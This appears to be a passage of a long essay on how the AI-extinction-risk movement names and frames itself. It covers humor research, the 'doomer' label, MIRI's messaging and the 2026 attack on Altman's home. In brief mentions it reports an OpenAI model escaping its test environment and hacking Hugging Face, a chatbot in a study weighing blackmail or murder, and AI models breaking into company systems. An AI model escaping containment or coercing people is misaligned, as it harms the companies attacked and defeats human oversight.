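A commenter replied with a list of silly names that had done well. "Brexit" was a play on "Grexit", Greece leaving the euro. "YIMBY" ("yes in my back yard") was a joke about an earlier joke, "NIMBY", and people who call themselves YIMBYs have built a coalition and changed housing policy. Opponents of a Florida education bill called it the "Don't Say Gay" bill, which helped turn respectable people against it. The commenter thought "woke" had been a huge success too, because activists had used the word to unite politicians, academics and voters in several countries against what it referred to.

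That last example supports the post as much as the reply. "Woke" began as a word that people used approvingly of themselves, and it became most useful to their opponents. "Don't Say Gay" was an attack from the start, so it didn't matter if the name made the bill look ridiculous, but a group that gives itself a ridiculous name helps its opponents ridicule it.

"Brexit" and "YIMBY" are better counterexamples, since supporters use both. They show that a name can start as a joke and end up in newspaper headlines. People who use a name often enough stop noticing the joke in it, and hardly anybody who says "Brexit" now thinks of "Grexit", the word it was modelled on. But "Brexit" and "YIMBY" are short and easy to say. This would take longer with "notkilleveryoneism", which has at least seven syllables and explicitly mentions killing everyone.

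A defender of the word would say that it mentions killing everyone on purpose, that this phrase is plainly serious, and that only the grammar is a joke.

There is also a psychological argument for joking about death. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on research suggesting that people reminded that they will die tend to defend themselves by playing down, avoiding or rejecting the message. The paper suggests that a warning like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may therefore catch people's attention but not hold it. A joke might let them stay with the subject longer.

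Medical research offers some support for this. *Health Message Outcomes of Humor Appeals* (2026), a systematic review, found that humor helps defuse distress about illnesses and treatments. Humor also seemed particularly useful with audiences who lack the motivation or ability to take in a health message. Most people lack the motivation to read a long essay about superintelligence, so this second finding is a fair argument for memes.

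But a voter who is less frightened of AI may do nothing, even though a patient who is less frightened of a test may be more willing to have it. John Cook, a researcher quoted in Nautilus' *A Scientist Walks Into a Bar*, thinks unrelieved doom can paralyze people, while an entirely hopeful and humorous message leaves them without urgency, so science communicators have to deal with both dangers.

### What experiments on humor have found

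*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies of humor and persuasion from various fields. The average correlation between humor and persuasion was 0.13, a small effect on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If 100 people got a funny message, 100 got a serious one, and half of the 200 were persuaded, that correlation would mean the funny message persuaded about 56 or 57 people and the serious one 43 or 44.

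Humor had a larger effect on what people learned (0.23) than on their attitudes (0.12) or intentions (0.09), which is a drawback for a movement that wants action. Moderately funny messages were more persuasive than barely or extremely funny ones. Jokes related to the message also worked better on people already involved in the topic, so "notkilleveryoneism" may work best on those who least need persuading.

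A joke might also persuade people slowly, if they first dismiss the message as only a joke, then forget that they dismissed it and remember the point. Researchers call this a sleeper effect, but Walter and colleagues found no support for it.

Humor helps slightly on average, but its effect may differ between selling people something pleasant and warning them about something terrible. Studies of warnings are less encouraging.

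*Not a Problem* (McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach, 2015) compared funny and serious public service announcements. In the first study, people saw matched pairs of announcements about the same social issue and judged the issue less important to solve after the funny version. In the second study, with a nonprofit that wanted to teach young adults about sexual health, the funny announcements prompted fewer people to look for health information than a serious one did.

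*Humorous Complaining* (McGraw, Warren and Kan, 2015) uses McGraw's theory that people laugh at things that seem wrong and okay at the same time. By that theory, a joke about a danger is funny only if it makes the danger seem partly okay, which would explain why joking about a concern can make it seem unserious. The paper's six studies looked at complaints on social media and in online reviews. Funny complaints were good for warning and entertaining other people and for making the complainer look good, but PsyPost's *Humorous complaining* (2015) reports that they were less likely to win sympathy or get the problem fixed.

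People worried about AI want to warn the public and get companies and governments to fix the problem. If joking about AI risk works like joking about a bad hotel stay, it helps with the warning but makes a fix less likely.

The closest thing to a test of jokes about death is a doctoral dissertation, *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices* (Schiro, 2016). Schiro ran four studies of ads for causes such as not texting while driving. Some of the ads showed a tombstone with either a humorous or a serious message. The humorous ads made the problem seem more trivial, even when people didn't find them funny. But people liked the funniest ads, and liking an ad made it more persuasive, so a very good joke could make up for the damage. Schiro concluded that funny ads aren't more persuasive but may be worth making because they can reach more people.

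This doesn't fully fit the finding that extremely funny messages do worse than moderately funny ones. But on either account, a joke that people don't find funny is the worst case, since it trivializes the danger without making anyone like the speaker. An experiment on social media posts about vaccination, with 190 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, is consistent with this. People who found the joke funny felt less pressured by the post. But the joke also had a separate effect, regardless of how funny they found it, of making them more resistant and in the end less favorable to vaccination.

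Someone seeing "notkilleveryoneism" for the first time may well not find it funny, because much of the joke depends on knowing what happened to the terms "AI safety" and "AI alignment".

Humor doesn't seem to make a speaker look incompetent. Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues tested this in *Wit meets wisdom*. In October 2020, they showed 2,212 Americans a made-up Twitter conversation that began with a cartoon about AI posted by a fictional scientist. Some people saw a satirical cartoon, some saw one with a machine behaving like a person, some saw a combination, and the rest saw a version without a joke. The combination amused people most. For each extra point of amusement on a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist about half a point more likable and the conversation about half a point more legitimate as a source of scientific information.

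These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Differences between the cartoons explained only about 1.3% of the variation in how amused people were. People who already like scientists or cartoons might rate everything higher. Even with the jokes, the average legitimacy rating was 3.39, below the middle of the scale. Frank and colleagues also deliberately chose gentle satire and warned that a harsher kind might backfire. The cartoon was about self-driving cars, the same subject that had led people to move away from the name "AI safety".

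None of these experiments tested a name. People see an ad once or twice, but they may read a name hundreds of times, until they no longer notice whether it is funny. The experiments are a better guide to first impressions than to how people react to a word they have known for years. First impressions still matter a good deal for a word that most people have never heard.

### Plz Don't Kill Us

The influencer camp Plz Don't Kill Us took place in July 2026 at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that the LessWrong community uses for conferences. Nearly sixty people moved in and spent the month making short videos. Aella and Ronny Fernandez ran the camp, and MIRI paid part of the cost. According to Transformer, participants paid no rent but had to post a video of at least fifteen seconds every day. Anyone who missed the 11:59 p.m. deadline had to leave.

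The videos could be about anything that wasn't needlessly cruel or carelessly misinformed, and the organizers tried hard to convince people that they didn't have to mention AI. They hoped some participants would build audiences who trusted them and later choose to talk about AI. The organizers also wanted to know some celebrities in case they ever needed them.

The joking style went beyond the name. The website was in Comic Sans, with floating rainbow sparkles, and the application form asked people whether they would rather have sex with a live cow or a dead one, and why. Keltan, an organizer who works for MIRI, said the question let people rule themselves out if they were going to be shocked by the others. The organizers wanted the joke to drive some outsiders away, which is what critics of "notkilleveryoneism" worry an in-joke will do.

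It also gave the press something other than AI to write about. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow* called the question the most bewildering on the form and said "creator bootcamp" meant "content farm".

Fernandez defends all this in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*. One of his reasons is very close to the argument for an ugly name. He is quite sure that the camp will never take money from Anthropic because of things like the cow question, and he thinks other people will be able to see that it can't be bought.

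People prefer to hear arguments from attractive speakers and are more easily convinced by them. Fernandez thinks it is mostly fine to use looks or style to get people to listen, but sad to use them to make an argument more convincing than it deserves to be. "Notkilleveryoneism" clearly meets this standard, because such an ugly word is very unlikely to make an argument more convincing.

Fernandez accepts that skeptics judge a cause by the average quality of the arguments they come across, so a lot of weak videos could make the case for AI risk look worse even if the best arguments were still available. But he thinks this objection is too clever to outweigh the simple point that more people should know if companies are gambling with everyone's lives. That is a good reason to make videos but a weaker reason to make silly ones, because the objection was about what people conclude after watching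 them.

The early results are mostly about reach. Keltan hoped the camp would get more views per dollar than advertising. One participant, Avisha NessAiver, got more than six million views and 800,000 likes for a TikTok video that corrected misinformation about how much water data centers use. Transformer notes that an influential essay on the same subject, by Andy Masley, got 452 likes. Liking a short video takes much less effort than reading a very long essay, but the gap is large enough to support the claim that videos and memes reach people whom essays don't.

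It is less clear whether this helped the cause. The video told people that one of AI's harms was smaller than they thought, and NessAiver was already an experienced science communicator. The camp's most viewed video was about a woman who runs to hug her best friend and then admits she texted her ex-boyfriend. Most participants didn't go viral, and the organizers hadn't yet done a full review when the camp ended.

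They did get some of what they wanted from Avalon Warren, who has over 1.3 million followers and used to post mostly about hair, makeup and fashion. She made a video about an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment earlier that summer and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Some people at the camp were uneasy about how they looked to others. Becca, an opera singer, said her friends feel an "automatic ick" when AI comes up. She had felt it herself at a protest against the race to build AI, and thought it made the campaigners "very dunkable" (easy to mock). CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the participants, thought the real problem was that people resent Silicon Valley and see those who warn about AI as part of it. If so, it won't matter much whether the name is funny or dignified.

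### Would a serious tone have worked better?

People who complain about the joke assume that others would listen to the same warning without it. A few tests of serious messages about AI suggest that it's hard to get people to listen to those too.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI: one frightening, one hopeful about ways to reduce the risk, and one that moved from fear to hope. A fourth group was the control. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most, and 9% of its readers rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

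But people also found the frightening article less credible, which partly canceled its effect. All three articles increased support for regulating AI, with no statistically significant differences among them. The frightening one increased support for a six-month pause the most. Johanna used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may explain the differences, and none of the articles was funny. Still, the result suggests that an alarming message can lose credibility even without jokes.

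Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's subject mattered more than its presentation. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last, and it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

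The method measures only how messages compare with one another. A message about existential risk could rank last, behind messages about jobs and children, and still persuade a fair number of people who heard it alone. But the existential risk messages weren't jokes, and people still preferred the others, so replacing "notkilleveryoneism" with a more sober term would remove only a small part of the difficulty.

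In the most recent test, in July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script appealed to respectable authorities, telling people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't, and the catastrophic risks still seemed implausible.

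For the second round, Engagious left out the three executives and described the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, because something like them had already happened.

The second script also included an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, and the researchers thought the admission had given them a familiar reference point. Because the script changed in both ways at once, we can't tell how much the admission helped. But much like Yudkowsky's joke among his friends, it showed these groups that the speaker knew how strange the subject sounded, and they didn't have to learn a new word first.

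## What did people say instead?

Yudkowsky's name "that could not be co-opted" didn't catch on with the people he meant it for. Landau-Taylor calls this unsurprising in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*. When the essay came out in early 2025, those people didn't agree on any name for themselves.

The LessWrong commenter who said that outsiders would choose their own name for the movement had already run into this problem. If the commenter wrote "AI safety", somebody would object that the term now meant a different group. Yudkowsky's replacement hadn't spread, so the movement was "without a name its members endorse". The commenter had to choose between an inaccurate name and a rude one, and used the rude one, "doomer".

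One person proposed opposing "Omnicidal AI", presumably because the initials also stand for OpenAI. Rob Bensinger came up with terms like "AGI eventualists" to group people by when they thought AGI should be built, if ever. Some researchers still use "AI existential safety", but the other suggestions don't seem to have caught on.

### "Doomer"

The rude commenter was replying to a LessWrong post that asked people to stop saying "doomer". The post's main objection was that the word turns a belief into an identity. You can ask a woman why she thinks AI has an 80% chance of causing disaster, but if you hear her called a doomer, you may start thinking about what doomers are like instead. The label may also make it harder for her to change her mind, because her friends are doomers too. The writer admitted to having reacted to other people's estimates with visible surprise, which put pressure on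 them to conform.

The label also came mostly from outsiders, many of whom used it as an insult, and it sounds like "boomer". People disagreed about what it meant, too. When the writer asked a few people at a party, some thought a doomer was someone who put the chance of disaster at 80% or higher. Others included anyone who thought the problem was worth worrying about, even at 5%, and others meant a particular group of researchers around MIRI.

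The writer preferred longer descriptions, such as "people who think AI is worth worrying about", and suggested that their length might help by discouraging people from talking about each other instead of the arguments. The writer offered "AI pessimist" for anyone who needed a short term. But one commenter pointed out that Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, are pessimistic about AI and also harshly critical of the doomers. Another commenter liked "MIRI-style pessimist", which is more precise but means nothing to a reader who hasn't heard of MIRI.

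A harsher commenter thought labels like "doomer" existed only to reduce an argument to something people could easily ignore. Many people on social media may use the word that way, but someone else reported that people at AI safety organizations in Berkeley often used it without intending an insult.

Journalists also needed a short word, and by 2026 they were using "doomer" in headlines. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), an Associated Press story that ran in Fortune, described the suspect in its headline as "a 20-year-old AI doomer". A few months earlier, Fortune (2026) had described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually do humanity more harm than good. By that definition, someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment and nothing worse is a doomer. The word's meaning has broadened much as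 that of "AI safety" did, though not because people wanted a respectable label.

"Doomer" is also a poor substitute for Yudkowsky's "AI notkilleveryoneism" because it describes what a person expects rather than what they are trying to do. Someone who works full-time to prevent a disaster they think is only 10% likely is clearly working on AI notkilleveryoneism but may not be a doomer.

### Saying it in a sentence

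Other people described the goal without giving it a name. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a commenter under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, 55% of Americans in one survey agreed with the statement and 12% disagreed.

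Yudkowsky meant his word to be one that AI companies would never adopt, yet three of their leaders signed a plain sentence about the same subject. They gave up little by signing, because the sentence doesn't identify who is creating the risk or specify what anyone should do about it. But the wording kept its meaning after they endorsed it, because they couldn't claim afterwards that they had meant a lesser problem, such as rude chatbots.

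MIRI was asking for much more, a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that many other organizations were already taking a diplomatic approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered down the message in public. It also thought audiences were tired of politics as usual and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Its most important reason for being blunt was that a politician who has heard only that AI needs better oversight has no reason to vote for something as big as a shutdown. MIRI accepted that it might get fewer invitations in the short term as a result.

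Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who started the nonprofit Palisade Research, learned to be blunt by talking to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he realized that technical terms like "mesa-optimizers" meant nothing to them. So he began saying, "I think we might all die," and they wanted to hear more.

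He told this story in 2026 to a group of video creators, at the end of an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required 60% of their content to be about AI's effects on society. Another speaker, Drew Spartz, said that his video about a chatbot that considered blackmail had flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. The video then got ten million views. Blunt words evidently attract viewers, though Spartz's example also shows how easy it is to pick the most frightening detail over the most representative one.

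Viewers may also remain unconvinced. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show that got 1.8 million views. Green himself said he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but added that he was a very optimistic person.

### Soares on courage

Soares wrote *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* in June 2025 for people who believe AI may kill everyone but talk about milder dangers. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The bravest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting in as little as three years.

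Soares urged people to speak with courage, and he thought they could be as polite as they liked. He approved of telling someone, "this is your most likely cause of death", if the speaker believed it. He disapproved when a person with the same belief said only that terrorists shouldn't get help with bioweapons, or that even a tiny chance of catastrophe deserved attention. He thought listeners could sense that the speaker was leaving something out.

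Soares's main evidence was the response to the book he and Yudkowsky were about to publish. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one didn't have time. This was much better than Soares had expected. But he also reported that most people who work in AI declined to comment and that no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. This counts against his argument, because the politicians he most wanted to persuade still seemed to think that agreeing with him openly was risky.

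Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed in the comments that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their concerns. But he thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it. The listener may wonder whether you think they're an idiot, and may not feel free to say it isn't obvious. Shlegeris tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

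Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He thought people who put the risk at 25% and people who put it above 90% argue so much that they forget what they agree on. Both groups think it is reckless for companies to try to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and he wanted them to start with that point. A skeptic in the discussion thought these arguments mattered much less than the fact that many people in AI safety work for AI companies.

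They also disagreed about SB 1047, the California bill. Shlegeris thought a stronger version would have been easier to attack, and he couldn't see who would have changed sides to support it. He thought politicians had become more receptive mostly because AI had become more capable. Soares recalled predicting that a bill about extinction would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate. He had also found congressional staff receptive as early as the summer of 2023, and he gave blunt speakers some of the credit for the later change. The two explanations are hard to separate, since more capable AI also gives people more reason to speak bluntly.

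Another commenter, who put the risk closer to 25%, couldn't honestly tell politicians that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. The commenter compared that message to what leftists in Iran had confidently said about the Shah's regime.

An organizer at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, also offered some practical evidence. The organizer had once expected people who joined for other reasons to start worrying about extinction, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI got the organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but "literally got zero uptake". Its media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organizer now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything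 PauseAI does.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about existential risk did worst and messages about jobs did best. But PauseAI was recruiting, and a subject that most people find less compelling than their jobs might still be the one that persuades a few of them to volunteer.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on September 16, 2025, and was on the New York Times best-seller list by October 5. Its title gives MIRI's position in six words, with no coined term to explain.

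Some reviewers still thought the book was silly. In the *New Statesman*, Gareth Watkins called it "not a serious book" and wrote that Yudkowsky's legacy was to have made the world "cheaper, sillier, and more Online". Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual. Others were impressed, including Tom Whipple, the science editor of the London *Times*, who found the book's claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Steven Levy thought the scenarios were too bizarre to be true but couldn't be sure. *Wired* published his article under the headline "The Doomers Who Insist AI Will Kill Us All", which used the opponents' label for Yudkowsky and Soares even though they had avoided giving themselves a funny one.

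In an essay published earlier that year, Landau-Taylor makes a more serious objection to spreading this message. He argues that people who hear that superintelligence is possible and enormously powerful may decide to build it. DeepMind's founder met his first investor, Peter Thiel, at an event held by MIRI under its earlier name. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI within months. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether their warnings might speed up AI. Both thought this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk.

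He expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did, by developing the technology for military use. The White House's enthusiasm for "Super Intelligence" in 2026 is consistent with that, although it had plenty of other reasons to want powerful AI. MIRI can reply that it now also tells people that whoever builds superintelligence will die too, which makes building it less attractive than hearing only that it would be powerful. But the founders Landau-Taylor describes had also heard about the danger, and they apparently concluded that they should build it themselves.

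### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarmism. She counted hundreds of organizations that wanted strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

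Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt named as by far the largest donor, answered that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, as leaders from both parties recognized. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a popular blog on effective altruism, had a better reply. He said that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors spent a billion dollars making Americans afraid of extinction, and Americans mostly fear unemployment, the money probably didn't cause the distrust. He also pointed out that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

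A finding by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, has since supported Adelstein's first point. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the group found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The comparison with China gives Sacks little support, since the two countries differ in far more than the number of AI safety nonprofits.

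Sacks is right that the money exists. The Future of Life Institute, for example, plans to spend $100,000 a month on online content about AI safety. But the other side has money too. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have also called the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied that people in the community were raising the alarm to help AI companies. He was more worried that many of them were "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies.

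By the fall of 2026, people outside the movement were also giving blunt warnings. Terzo (2026), in *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim*, reports that Gates warned in October that AI could kill a billion people, and that Sacks responded by questioning whether any regulation could work. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* also uses a billion deaths as its threshold, but Gates gave his warning without the movement's vocabulary.

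### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reports that the Justice Department charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and arson, and accused him of then trying to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Investigators found a document that warned of human extinction by AI and included a threat of murder. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

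Altman first suggested that a critical magazine article about him was to blame, a claim that Mother Jones (2026) called unsubstantiated. About a week after the attack, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* (Angelo, 2026) reported on an interview with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Lehane thought some of the conversation about AI was irresponsible, and said that such ideas "do have consequences". He described "the doomers" as one extreme, with "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity", and people who promise that everyone will live by the beach and paint watercolors as the other. NonZero Newsletter reports that Weiss-Blatt read some of the suspect's online posts and blamed a long process of radicalization by talk of existential risk.

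The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a reply that blaming the AI safety community wasn't appropriate. According to the reply, people could still misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalization had to be a constant effort. Axios saw no clear trend of AI-related violence. In another recent attack, which had no obvious connection to extinction, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who supported a data center, and left a sign that said "no data centers".

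Lehane's complaint is also awkward for his company, because Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023. After the attack, Altman wrote that much of the criticism of his industry came from sincere concern about the stakes, and called this concern quite valid. He asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Lehane is probably right that the belief can be dangerous. Someone who thinks a company is about to kill his family has a motive for violence that someone annoyed by a chatbot doesn't. But a person could get that belief from Altman's past warnings as easily as from Yudkowsky's book, and it would be just as frightening under the name "AI notkilleveryoneism". People who hold the belief could avoid spreading it only by not saying what they think will happen.

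They have more choice about how they describe the people involved. In the comments on *A case for courage*, one person wanted campaigners to call AI developers evil and ostracize them until they repented. Another replied that people can do evil things without being evil, and that calling them evil leaves them no gradual way to change their minds. Soares's advice to name the danger plainly doesn't require vilifying anyone.

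### A poll about survival

In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data reported the figure that November in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. Respondents evidently didn't need the word "notkilleveryoneism" to understand a question about survival and say they were worried.

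This is compatible with the Seismic Foundation's finding, because someone can be concerned about extinction when a pollster brings it up and still be more concerned about losing a job. The 73% also includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned, many of whom may never do anything about it. In an earlier LessWrong discussion of polls like this, one person was baffled that AI notkilleveryoneism could be "both a tiny minority and a majority at the same time". Another thought most people were already worried but didn't know that most others were too.

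The poll can't show that any name caused the concern. It measured how people felt in one month, and by then they could have heard about the danger for years from films, Hinton, Altman, a best-selling book or opponents complaining about doomers. AI had also become far more capable, and that summer the news included AI models breaking into real companies' systems. Even a steep rise in concern since 2023 wouldn't show which of these was responsible. "AI notkilleveryoneism" is one of the least likely causes, because few of the people Quinnipiac called would have come across it.
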